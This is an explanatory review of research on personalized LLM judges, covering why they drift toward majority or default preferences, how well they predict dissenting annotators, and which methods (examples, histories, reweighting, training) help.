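When the annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges most often gave the majority's label, which made up about two-thirds of their errors. When the annotator agreed with the majority, the judges were right about 52% of the time on harmlessness and 58% on helpfulness. Their accuracy was roughly 15 and 22 points lower, respectively, when the annotator disagreed.

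The scores of 37% and 36% on deviation items are only about three points above random guessing. Alignment lift is a fairer measure of success. On harmlessness, the judges departed from the majority on about 60% of deviation items and 48% of other items, a lift of 0.117, and the lift on helpfulness was 0.147. Some of this lift may be unrelated to the individual, because people tend to disagree about close calls, and any judge is more likely to depart from the majority on those.

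The judges were also less accurate at predicting annotators who disagreed with the others more often (r = −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness). With 21 annotators per task, the exact size of these correlations is uncertain. The relationship remained after controlling for how often each annotator chose "neutral", though on helpfulness it was no longer quite statistically significant.

For many annotators, always predicting their most frequent label would have done about as well as using a personalized judge. This method was 1.9 points more accurate than the average personalized judge on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

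### Far from the majority or far from the default

The results for individual annotators suggest that examples help more when a person disagrees with the judge's default than when they disagree with the majority. On harmlessness, the unconditioned judges agreed with nine of the 21 annotators less than 45% of the time. Examples raised the average accuracy for eight of those nine, but lowered it for ten of the other twelve. On helpfulness, accuracy rose for all six annotators who started below 45% and fell for ten of the other fifteen.

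In one extreme case, the unconditioned judges matched an annotator's harmlessness verdicts only 12% of the time, while judges with examples matched them 53% of the time. The annotator probably chose "neutral" for most pairs. That was the most common human answer on the task, but the unconditioned judges almost never gave it. Regression to the mean explains part of the pattern, but a rise from 12% to 53% is too large for it to be the main reason.

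The four models in PERSONAJUDGE were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at recognizing when a person would have no preference. In another part of their study, Nyachhyon and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label real comments about migration. Once the instructions allowed the models to answer that a comment expressed no view, they identified most such comments correctly. This result doesn't show whether newer judges also predict dissenters better.

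Dissenters are also harder to predict for models other than these four, and in tasks other than judging chatbot replies. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of algorithm that predict each annotator's ratings separately, using a large collection of datasets. The algorithms generally did better on annotators who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better on those who had supplied more ratings, so a shortage of data about dissenters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task that has little to do with taste or politics, where annotators label the unstated link between two pieces of text.

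That last result may simply arise because some people who disagree with the majority are careless or inconsistent, and no judge could accurately predict their choices. Others disagree because they have settled views of their own. He and colleagues did not ask their annotators to judge the same pairs again later, so their results cannot separate the two groups.

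## Why do judges fall back on their defaults?

Sometimes a judge falls back on its default because the popular answer is the best guess about a person. But some judges also make poor use of the information in a persona. Instruction tuning seems to contribute to this, although the studies so far do not show which part of the training is responsible.

### When the popular answer is the best guess

Suppose again that 80 of 100 users prefer reply A and 20 prefer reply B. Some of their profiles mention a trait that 40% of the users who prefer B have, compared with 20% of those who prefer A. Of the users with the trait, 8 prefer B and 16 prefer A, so even in this group only a third prefer B.

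Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. In terms of odds, it is

odds of B given the trait = odds of B × (share with the trait among those who prefer B / share with the trait among those who prefer A)

The odds of B start at 20 to 80, or 1/4. The trait doubles them to 1/2, a probability of one third, so a judge that aims to be right as often as possible still answers A. If it answered B for everyone with the trait, it would be right for 72 users instead of 80.

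B becomes the better guess only when its odds exceed 1, so the trait would have to be more than four times as common among people who prefer B as among those who prefer A. This threshold rises as opinion becomes more one-sided, from 1.5 times when 60% of people prefer A to nine times when 90% do. Even an ideal judge would therefore predict people with unpopular opinions less accurately, which may explain part of the accuracy gap in the previous section.

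Several weak clues can together change a verdict. Three unrelated traits that each double the odds would raise them from 1/4 to 2. But the facts in a profile often overlap. Once a judge has a person's age, the fact that the person is retired adds little.

A judge that reports a probability keeps information that would be lost in a single verdict. Here the probability of B is 33% for the 24 users with the trait and about 16% for the other 76, which adds up to the correct total of 20 users who prefer B. If the judge gave only verdicts, it would choose A for all 100 users, as if the profiles had made no difference. A probability also helps when more evidence arrives. If the probability of B is one third, another independent clue that more than doubles the odds of B is enough to change the verdict. The certainty scores that Dong and colleagues collected provide similar information less precisely,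 since a stated certainty of 80 may not mean an 80% chance of being right.

Whether A is the right verdict also depends on the goal. A judge that answered B only for users with the trait would be right for 80% of the users who prefer A and 40% of those who prefer B. Its balanced accuracy would be 60%, compared with 50% for a judge that always answered A. If the developer cares equally about both groups, the judge should follow the weak clue.

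This argument justifies falling back only on the majority's preference, and only when the judge has a roughly correct estimate of it. It therefore doesn't cover defaults that few people share. In the harmlessness task, the unconditioned judges almost never chose "neutral", the most common human label. The argument also doesn't justify avoiding low ratings when the group in the persona often gives them.

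For ratings, similar reasoning favours predictions that stay close to the average. If predictions have a correlation of r with people's real deviations from the item mean, the squared error is smallest when the predictions vary r times as much as the real answers. As a rough check, Ahn and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.1 on the Megastudy give an r of about 0.21, so predictions about a fifth as varied as the human answers would have minimised the error. The actual predictions were typically 63% as varied. The two figures average over questions in different ways, but the gap is large. By this standard, the model's predictions differed too much from person to person.

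### Missing information or unused information?

Whether judges rely on their defaults more than they should depends on how well a persona predicts a person's ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this without a language model by fitting a statistical model to ten datasets of subjective ratings, on matters such as toxicity and irony. The model separated the effect of each text from that of the annotators' recorded traits, which explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings.

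Two of the datasets came from POPQUORN, the source of the politeness and offensiveness ratings in the studies of race and gender described earlier. Annotators' traits explained 1.4% of the variation in politeness ratings and 2.9% in offensiveness ratings, while differences between the texts explained about 44% and 29%. A judge given only a demographic profile should therefore rate most of these texts nearly the same as it would without the profile. By contrast, a person's traits, attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 American presidential election.

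Hu and Collier also tested language models on survey questions. Personas helped more on questions where people's traits better predicted their answers. One 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variation that a linear regression trained on the human answers could explain. This suggests a language model can use most of the relevant information when the link between a trait and an answer is strong.

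The comparison by Ahn and colleagues is less favourable to language models. The simple statistical model that beat the language model on the same records was a ridge regression, which gives each fact in a record a weight and chooses the weights that minimize

Σ(d − Σβₖxₖ)² + λΣβₖ²

Here d is a person's deviation from the item mean, xₖ is a fact from the record, βₖ is its weight, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty stops the regression from relying heavily on coincidences among hundreds of facts. Ahn and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each question and tested it only on people whose answers they had not used to fit it. The regression explained two to three times as much of the variation in deviations as the language model did.

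But the regression had a large advantage because it had learned from other people's answers to the same question, up to about 1,600 of them in Twin-2K-500. A judge comparing two new replies has no such answers, because nobody has judged those replies yet.

Even with this advantage, the regression explained only about a quarter of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500. Some of the rest may lie in patterns too complicated for a linear formula, but much of it is probably missing from the records. The shortfall may therefore be due more to missing information than to unused information.

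Given the same profiles, crowd workers in the study by Dong and colleagues were right about as often as GPT-4, which also suggests that the profiles were at fault. The comparison covered only 300 cases, so people could still be several points more accurate than the model. But the profiles do seem to have contained little useful information. In a larger test on the same survey, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 63% to 59% when the researchers removed everything from the profiles except religion.

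These results are compatible. Like the language model, the crowd workers were at a disadvantage because they had not seen how other people answered. Their scores suggest that GPT-4 missed little that an ordinary reader would notice in a short profile. The regression shows that a long record can contain patterns that are hard to find without other people's answers.

Neither comparison can show that a judge failed to use a fact whose relevance was obvious. The incongruous personas that Liu and colleagues tested come closer, because the prompts stated the person's opinion outright, yet a conflicting group label made the models less likely to follow it. Without such a conflict, a model can follow a stated preference very well. Gemini 3 Flash was right at least 98% of the time when it received users' actual criteria.

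### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The two versions in each pair had the same size and initial training, so the later training is the most likely cause of any difference in how they respond to the same persona. Missing information can't explain such a difference, because both versions receive the same persona.

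Adding a persona brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the annotators it described. The average gain in similarity was small (+0.014) but positive for every group. The gain remained with interview-style wording, which changed no group's result by more than 0.007. The instruction-tuned models, by contrast, had the mix of gains and losses described earlier.

The gain for base models could have been an artefact, because these models spread their probability widely over the five ratings. On a scale from 0 (all the probability is on one rating) to 1 (an even spread), base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. A nearly flat prediction partly overlaps with any group's ratings, so a persona could raise the similarity score by slightly reshaping that prediction, even if the model's most probable rating stayed wrong.

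Mode accuracy measures only first choices, so such reshaping does not raise it. Personas still improved mode accuracy for 10 of the 11 base models, with an average gain of 0.032, or about three more correct texts per hundred. Gains for the instruction-tuned models stayed near zero. The personas therefore changed the base models' first choices, more often for the better than for the worse.

A better fit doesn't prove that base models have a better grasp of how groups differ. Without a persona, they rated comments as more offensive than people did, and nearly every profile lowered their ratings. That would improve the fit for most groups whatever the profile said. Subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes any shift that the two profiles share. The table does this with the shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues report, on their scale from 0 to 1:

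| Task | Difference | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

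On offensiveness, the base models reproduced the difference between Black and White annotators almost exactly, while the instruction-tuned models made it about 50% too large. On politeness, both kinds of model got the direction wrong. On intimacy, the instruction-tuned models were closer than the base models to the human differences. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened stereotypes about who takes offence, but it didn't always make the models worse at representing differences between groups.

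Base models are not better judges overall. Without a persona, instruction-tuned models' ratings were 0.077 closer to human ratings than base models' were, and adding a persona improved base models by far less than that.

The comparison also can't show which part of the tuning matters. Instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training, such as imitating example answers, learning from people's preferences and learning to refuse harmful requests, and the released pairs differ in all of these at once. The prompt format differed too. The instruction-tuned models received the question as a chat message, while the base models received it as plain text. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore call instruction tuning a "possible source" of the uneven effects. Testing a model after each stage of its training would help separate the effects of the stages.

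### Other evidence about tuning

A second comparison of base models and their tuned versions found that both misjudge group differences, but in opposite ways. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three such pairs on 59 questions from an American survey on economic issues. In one test, the models answered as individual participants from groups such as Republicans or people with high incomes, and another language model sorted their free-text answers into the survey's categories. The base models' answers were closer to the human distribution than the tuned models' answers for every group.

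In this test, the base models shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models exaggerated them to about twice their real size. The base models were also better at ranking which groups were most alike. The tuned models' answers were much more repetitive, even though the researchers had raised the setting that controls randomness.

In a second test, the models directly estimated what share of a group would choose each answer, and the tuned models generally did better than the base models. On a measure similar to Earth Mover's Distance, the larger tuned Olmo model had an average error of 0.35 when it estimated the shares and 0.64 when it answered as individuals. Its base version had errors of 0.46 and 0.44. The tuned model could therefore describe a group's opinions fairly well but did not reproduce them when playing its members, which is further evidence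 that some information goes unused. The gap resembles the difference between reporting a probability and giving a single verdict.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested a setup closer to a judge that learns from a person's earlier choices. The models received a short task description and several examples, often one person's answers, and then had to predict the next answer. In 76 comparisons between base and tuned models, tuning significantly lowered accuracy 35 times and raised it 7 times. On tests of general ability with the same format, tuning usually helped or made no difference, so the tuned models had not simply lost the ability to learn from examples.

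However, two of the seven improvements were on predicting an individual's preferences between chatbot replies, the task closest to a judge's work. On one such dataset, tuning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6% for Gemma and from 36.0% to 39.5% for Llama, but lowered it from 52.0% to 46.3% for Qwen. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that this task is unusual because developers tune models on almost exactly these preferences. A harmful effect on survey answers may therefore not carry over to judging chatbot replies.

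They suggest three possible reasons for the general decline but tested none of them. Tuning may give a model expectations too strong for a few examples to override, focus too much on tasks with one right answer, or fit particular benchmarks too closely. The first is closest to regression toward the default. For instance, a judge with a strong expectation that thorough replies are better might barely change how it weights detail after seeing Marta choose three short ones.

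A model can remain just as steerable after more training, and the content of that training seems to matter more than the amount. Sorensen and colleagues also trained the base models on varied human answers and other data with many possible outputs. The resulting models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons on new tasks, beat it in three and fell short in two.

The effect of tuning also depends on how much people disagree. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, instruction-tuned models did better than base models on questions where most people agreed, but worse where answers varied widely. If judging follows the same pattern, tuning would help most on questions where people agree, which is where a persona is least needed. It could then raise a judge's average accuracy while making the judge less accurate for people who disagree with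 the majority.

In some earlier studies, tuned models did better with personas. Liu and colleagues found that models wrote a persona's stated opinion more reliably after training on human feedback, and in Hu and Collier's survey test, large preference-tuned models did best. Tuning may make models better at following an explicit statement about a person but worse at inferring how people within a group differ. That would fit most of these findings, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

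### Preferences inside the model

Grief-Albert and colleagues mention two possible explanations for how tuning could have these effects. The first is that tuning trains a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, so a tuned model with a persona may be playing an assistant who is playing somebody else. The assistant's own preferences might then continue to influence every persona. The second, simpler explanation is that tuning just makes outputs less varied.

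Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices they calculated a score for how strongly the model favoured each task. They then fitted the formula

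predicted score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations after the model has read a task, b is a constant, and w gives a weight to each activation. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted score. Gilg and colleagues learned this direction from the default assistant alone, with no persona in the prompt.

They then gave the model six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a character who enjoys causing harm. While the model read each pair of tasks, they pushed its activations along the direction for one task and in the opposite direction for the other. Averaged over the six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 95% of the time under the strongest push in its favour. A direction learned from the default assistant could therefore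 control every persona's choices.

The direction seems to represent how much the current persona favours a task, whatever the persona's tastes are. The researchers chose which task to push the model toward, and the push worked even when it favoured a harmless task for the cruel character. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the assistant's preferences lie beneath every persona.

The unsteered predictions support this reading. The formula's predictions for the cruel character correlated positively with that character's own preferences (0.24), even though those preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). If the formula had only been predicting what the assistant would like, its predictions should also have correlated negatively with the cruel character's preferences. The positive correlation is weak, so the personas share only part of whatever represents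 their preferences.

Gilg and colleagues also checked directly for a pull toward the assistant. They fitted the formula separately for each persona, applied it to the others and examined the errors. The predictions leaned toward the persona used for fitting. After correcting for this, they found that the remaining errors resembled the mathematician's preferences most, with the assistant second and about level with two other personas. So there was no special pull toward the assistant, at least for these personas. But each persona's prompt described its likes and dislikes at length, so the result may not apply to a profile that gives only age and race.

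The steering result also comes from a single model, and the same method did not produce a comparable effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers trained a cruel character into that model instead of describing it in a prompt, a formula fitted to either the assistant's or the character's preferences barely predicted the other's. Formulas did carry over between the assistant and trained-in characters in a small Llama model, so the failure is not general.

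The task also differs from judging, because Gemma was choosing what to do while playing a character, whereas a judge predicts which reply another person would prefer. A judge could represent Marta's preferences accurately and still give the verdict it would have given without her profile. Researchers could test for this by learning one direction from a judge's unconditioned verdicts and another from its predictions about particular people, then checking which controls its final answer when they disagree.

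## What makes a judge follow the person more closely?

Judges usually follow a person more closely when they have evidence of that person's own choices. Rewording the prompt helps less and can make the verdicts worse. But most reported gains are averages over all users. In a recent test that separated people with unusual opinions from the rest, the method helped them slightly less than it helped everyone else.

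### Changing only the prompt

Changing the prompt requires nothing from the user. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompts on a task close to judging. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, read a Netflix user's viewing history and a row of recommended titles, then predicted whether the user would play one of them or skip the row. The two outcomes were equally common in the test data, but with a simple prompt the model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip".

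The researchers scored each prompt with macro-F1, which gives the two outcomes equal weight, so a judge can't do well by always answering "play". Asking for brief reasoning before the verdict raised the score by 4.2%, but most of the more elaborate prompts lowered it. One instructed the model to classify the user as a type, such as a binge watcher or a casual viewer, and then reason in a way that suited that type. It lowered the score by 18.4%, and the model predicted "play" almost six times as often as "skip". A prompt that required specific evidence from the history lowered the score by 25.9%.

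More reasoning may not help because the same history can support either prediction. Ziabari and colleagues used a more capable model to generate arguments for both outcomes in 1,246 cases, then discarded every case in which either argument contained invented or misdescribed details. That left 960 cases (77%) with factually sound arguments for opposite conclusions. For one user, who skipped the row, recent light-hearted viewing supported "play" and a longer-standing taste for intense drama supported "skip".

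This result shows that an explanation full of facts about a person is weak evidence that the verdict suits that person. For example, a judge could defend the long pancake reply to Marta by arguing that an electrician would want to know how the heat builds up. The model was told to argue each side, so the result doesn't show that it would waver if asked for one verdict.

For groups, a more useful change is to ask the model what share of the group would give each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared several ways of getting a group's opinions out of a model. It scored each by the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the real one, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.278 when it wrote out 30 simulated answers. Using the probabilities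 GPT-4 assigned to the answer options gave a score of 0.550, worse than the 0.363 for treating every option as equally likely.

Occhipinti and colleagues used probabilities of this last kind in their study of race and gender, so their judges may hold more information about groups than the results suggest. A developer still can't tell from a stated percentage which side of a divided group Marta is on. The developer could act only on a judge's high-certainty verdicts, but in the tests of GPT-4 described earlier, that meant discarding most verdicts.

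### Examples instead of descriptions

Worked examples need some existing data but no change to the model. Meister and colleagues compared them with persona descriptions, using five models that are now old. The persona version told the model to simulate a group, such as Democrats, and the other version added that group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The examples brought the answers of every model except GPT-3.5 closer to the groups' answers, and they also helped crowd workers who attempted the same task.

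Examples also reduced stereotyping. The researchers asked 346 people how likely they were to read particular books. When the models were given only a persona, their simulated Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. Adding examples made these gaps much smaller. A persona alone can therefore lead a model to exaggerate a group's tastes when a few real answers would have shown how ordinary they are.

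The models were harder to steer on books than on political questions. This matters for judges because a preference between two chatbot replies is probably more like a taste in books than a view on immigration.

These results concern groups, not individuals or dissenters within a group. The closest equivalent for individuals is in the study by He and colleagues, where past judgments with spoken reasons raised average accuracy but left the judges weak on deviation items. Lee and colleagues' five rated images did not help at all. Those images illustrated the points of the rating scale, whereas the survey examples were the questions most similar to the one being asked. Similarity to the question may make an example useful, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

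### Using a person's history

Many services already have a history of each user's choices. A developer can give the judge that history directly or have a model summarize it first. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) tested both options on films and books, with 500 users for each.

Llama 4 Scout read 80% of a user's past ratings and wrote a summary of the user's tastes, with instructions for applying it. The same model then acted as the judge and predicted the user's other ratings. It received the summary, the original ratings or both. The table gives the average error on a scale that runs up to 5:

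| Evidence given to the judge | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Rating history | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.91 | 1.04 |

For films and books, the history alone gave the best predictions, and adding the summary made them worse. This may be because the summaries were too general. One describes a user who likes action, adventure, science fiction and drama from the 1980s to the 2000s, with complex stories and iconic characters, which would fit a great many people who watch films.

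In the study by Ma and colleagues, by contrast, raw histories lowered accuracy, and a planner that turned them into criteria removed the loss. The two results are compatible because the planner wrote criteria for each question, while Otero and Parapar used one general summary for every item. Past film ratings are also more direct evidence of how someone will rate another film than old questions are of how they will judge a new reply.

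For films, the summary had the advantage of reducing the link between how highly a recommendation system ranked and how popular its suggestions were. A judge that favours popular items will tend to reward systems that suggest them. Otero and Parapar had the judges score 31 systems and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched a ranking by the popularity of the items suggested. With only the summary, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.15 lower than in an evaluation based on users' own ratings. With both the summary and the history, it was about 0.2 lower, while the history alone made little consistent difference. Otero and Parapar suggest that familiar titles in the history prompt the judge to favour other familiar titles. For books, the summary strengthened the correlation in most comparisons, perhaps because that catalogue contained only popular books.

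Popularity is only an indirect sign that the model is falling back on majority preferences, and Otero and Parapar give no separate results for users with unusual tastes. They also didn't test a judge without user information, so the errors don't show how far the user's history moved the model from its default.

The study does show that a judge can rank systems accurately while getting individual people's ratings wrong. The judge with only a summary was off by more than a point on a typical film rating. Yet on one standard measure, its ranking of the 31 systems was almost identical to the ranking based on users' own ratings, with a correlation of 0.98.

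### Ten comparisons per subject

Histories contain whatever a user happened to do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseJudge*, instead start from ten pairs of replies in each subject, with the user's choice marked. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and writes a short statement of what the choice suggests about the user's preferences.
2. The judge applies each statement, one at a time, to all ten pairs.
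3. A program tries different combinations of statements, takes a majority vote within each, and keeps the combination that best reproduces the user's choices.
4. For a new pair, the judge gives one verdict per remaining statement, and the majority verdict counts.

The third step is needed because a single choice is easy to misread. Among ten statements about maths answers, some describe a user who wants every step verified, while others describe one who finds extra verification unnecessary.

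Three annotators each compared the same 1,000 pairs across eight subjects, including code, translation and creative writing. Four judges matched the annotators' choices 60.3% to 66.9% of the time without any statements and 67.9% to 72.8% of the time with them, an average gain of 7.4 points.

This gain may not be personal, because a judge could score 73% without knowing anything about how the annotators differ. All three annotators agreed on 491 pairs, and one disagreed with the other two on the remaining 509, so a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would be right 83% of the time (49.1% + 50.9% × 2/3). Li and colleagues do not report accuracy for the dissenting annotator in each split pair.

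The statements may help more where people disagree. Gains averaged 3.3 points on general questions, where the annotators were unanimous 68% of the time, and 12.0 points on translation, where they were unanimous 40% of the time. This would be expected if the statements captured individual taste. But the pattern is inconsistent, since code had the least agreement and a gain of only 7.8 points. The judges also had more room to improve on translation, which may explain part of the larger gain there.

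Part of the gain may come from steadier judging. Llama 3.1 8B picked the same reply in both orders 60% of the time without the statements and 68% with them, and a majority vote can make a judge more consistent whatever the statements contain. Steadier judging can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B became 5.9 points more accurate without becoming more consistent. Giving each annotator's judge the statements written for another annotator would show how much of the improvement depended on matching the statements to the person.

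### Changing the weight of each quality

A statement such as "prefers concise answers" leaves the judge to decide how much conciseness should count. Cao and colleagues set the weight of each quality directly. Their approach depends on judges seeing roughly the same qualities in a reply even when they disagree about which reply is better.

They checked this with the verdicts described earlier, which cover 21 judges, 87 attributes and 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets. Without the two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they picked the same winner and 85.9% when they picked different winners. A small study of people had a similar result: on 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them, seven raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices.

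Agreement was lower than average on some important criteria. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0%. Reweighting the criteria can't correct a verdict if the judge is wrong about which reply is accurate.

To adapt a judge, Cao and colleagues first have it compare the two replies on each attribute, in both orders. They then fit the formula from their study of judges' priorities to a different target:

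Pr(reply A is preferred) ≈ σ(b + w · d)

The symbols mean the same as before, but the weights w now predict the preferred reply recorded in a dataset instead of the judge's verdict. The language model stays the same.

Two weights are enough to reverse the verdict on Marta's pancake question. Let A be the short reply, and let d be +1 when A has more of a quality and −1 when the long reply does. With b at 0 and invented weights, the calculation is:

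| | d | Judge's weights | Marta's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | +1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Explanatory depth | −1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Probability of preferring the short reply | | 31% | 77% |

The judge's description of the two replies is identical in both columns. Only the importance of each quality has changed.

Fitting new weights raised average agreement with the recorded preferences from 66.48% to 71.97% on held-out pairs, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset contributed a lot to this gain because clear differences in style between its replies made the preferred one easy to predict. Without that dataset, the average gain was 3.99 points.

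The number of labels matters. For four judges, these were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Labels per dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | +2.23 | +0.47 | −0.83 | −0.24 |
| 64 | +2.18 | +1.09 | −0.25 | +1.44 |
| 128 | +2.93 | +1.50 | +1.08 | +2.07 |
| 256 | +3.99 | +4.06 | +1.67 | +3.25 |
| All (about 2,000) | +5.69 | +4.84 | +3.49 | +5.13 |

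With 32 labels, two of the four judges did worse than before reweighting. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels. Fine-tuning the models on 256 labels per dataset was less effective than reweighting, with changes between −2.10 and +1.91 points. With all the labels, though, fine-tuning beat reweighting for three of the four judges.

Cao and colleagues also tried naming the six most important attributes in the prompt, which is similar to stating a preference in a persona. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Fitting weights to the same six attributes raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points, and was clearly better for three judges and about equal for the fourth. Using only six attributes also requires far fewer requests to the model, since comparing all 87 in both orders takes 174 requests for every pair of replies.

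However, Cao and colleagues fitted one set of weights to each dataset, not to each user. Most of the datasets record many people's choices, so the weights will tend to reflect what those people have in common. Reweighting can therefore move a judge from its own default toward the majority preference, which would help many users but not those who disagree with the majority. In principle, the same procedure could use Marta's choices alone, but she might have to compare more than a hundred pairs of replies first, and nobody has yet shown that the gains would be as large for one person as for a dataset.

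### Training on what people did

Training usually needs far more data, though users don't always have to supply it deliberately. Netflix already had records of what people played and skipped, and Ziabari and colleagues used these to train their judge in two stages. A larger model wrote an argument for each outcome in every case. In the first stage, the judge learned to imitate the argument that matched what the user did. In the second, it learned to prefer that argument over the opposing one, through direct preference optimization.

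Macro-F1 was 32.2% higher than with the original model and simple prompt. The judge matched Netflix's existing evaluation system, which relies on many hand-designed measurements.

The arguments contributed little. The same two training stages with only the words "play" and "skip" raised the score by 30.6%, so most of the gain came from learning what people had done. Some of it came from correcting the model's default. Before training, the judge predicted "play" three times as often as "skip", and afterwards it predicted the two about equally often. A judge can make that correction without learning anything about individual users. Ziabari and colleagues report only averages, so their results don't show whether viewers with unusual tastes benefited. In survey prediction, as described earlier, fine-tuning made answers more varied but matched them to the wrong people more often.

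Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, designed a training method specifically for personas with atypical opinions. The model receives each persona as ordinary text and as a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning. The text preserves the details, while the vector should keep the persona stable as the conversation grows. As the model works through a person's answers to earlier questions, training alternates between two objectives. The first moves the model's internal representation of the person closer to the answer that person gave and further from the other options. The second trains the model to produce that answer in words. A final round of light fine-tuning adapts the model to the task.

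They tested three small models on real American survey data, using people who were not in the training set. A persona counted as incongruous when the person's opinion differed from the most common one in their group, which was true in about 61% of cases. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly with a plain prompt and after the full method:

| Model | Congruous, prompt only | Congruous, full method | Incongruous, prompt only | Incongruous, full method |
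|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 35.4 | 28.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 | 39.8 | 27.8 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 8B | 28.5 | 40.6 | 26.8 | 38.2 |

This is direct evidence of a gain of 5.5 to 11.4 points for people who disagree with their group. But congruous personas gained more with every model, so the gap between the two kinds of persona widened slightly. Even the best model was wrong about most incongruous answers. The full method also gave the model more of each person's earlier answers than the plain prompt did, so the training can't account for all of the improvement.

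The Llama figures are less reliable than the others. Chu and colleagues report that Llama answered 48.4% of political questions correctly overall, but only 17.9% for congruous personas and 12.3% for incongruous ones. These figures cannot all be right. The method also predicts survey answers and writes statements in character, but nobody has tested whether it improves verdicts on pairs of replies.

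Chu and colleagues sorted about 400 remaining failures by type. The most common was still a return to the default: in 36% of them, the persona faded as the conversation grew longer, and the answers drifted back to what the model would have said without it. In 27%, the summary vector lost details of a complicated persona, and in 24%, the model represented the persona correctly but didn't reflect it in its text. In most of the rest, the model turned a person with conflicting opinions into a consistent one, for instance by making a social liberal who supports military spending agree with other liberals.

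## What does this mean for a judge that is meant to serve every user?

A judge that falls back on its default preferences can choose replies that some users don't want, and nobody can detect the mistake from its verdicts alone. Anyone who relies on such a judge therefore needs other evidence, ideally from the users themselves.

### How one error spreads

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 users prefer reply A, 20 prefer reply B, and the judge picks A for everyone. If a service drafts both replies and shows each user the judge's pick, all 100 users receive A. If the developer then asks the same judge whether each user got the reply they would prefer, it answers yes all 100 times, although only 80 users did.

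The judge would also penalize an improvement. If a new version of the service gave B to the 20 users who want it, everyone would get their preferred reply, but the judge would report that only 80 did. A developer who trusted these reports would keep the old version.

The error lasts longer if the judge's verdicts become training data. A common training method rewards preferred replies while holding the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case the result is

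odds of A = starting odds of A × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

where a larger β holds the model back more strongly. With the users' real choices, the ratio of shares is 80/20 = 4. If the model was equally likely to write either reply at the start and β is 1, it will write A four times as often as B. If β is 0.1, the odds of A become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude.

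The starting model also affects the result. If it writes B only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 on the users' real choices lowers that to about 0.25%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small, older models.

Training can therefore suppress B even when the labels are accurate, but a developer with accurate labels can try to prevent it. The judge's labels, however, record 100 votes for A and none for B, so no choice of β would preserve B. Showing the model each user's profile wouldn't help either, because nothing in the data indicates that anyone wants B.

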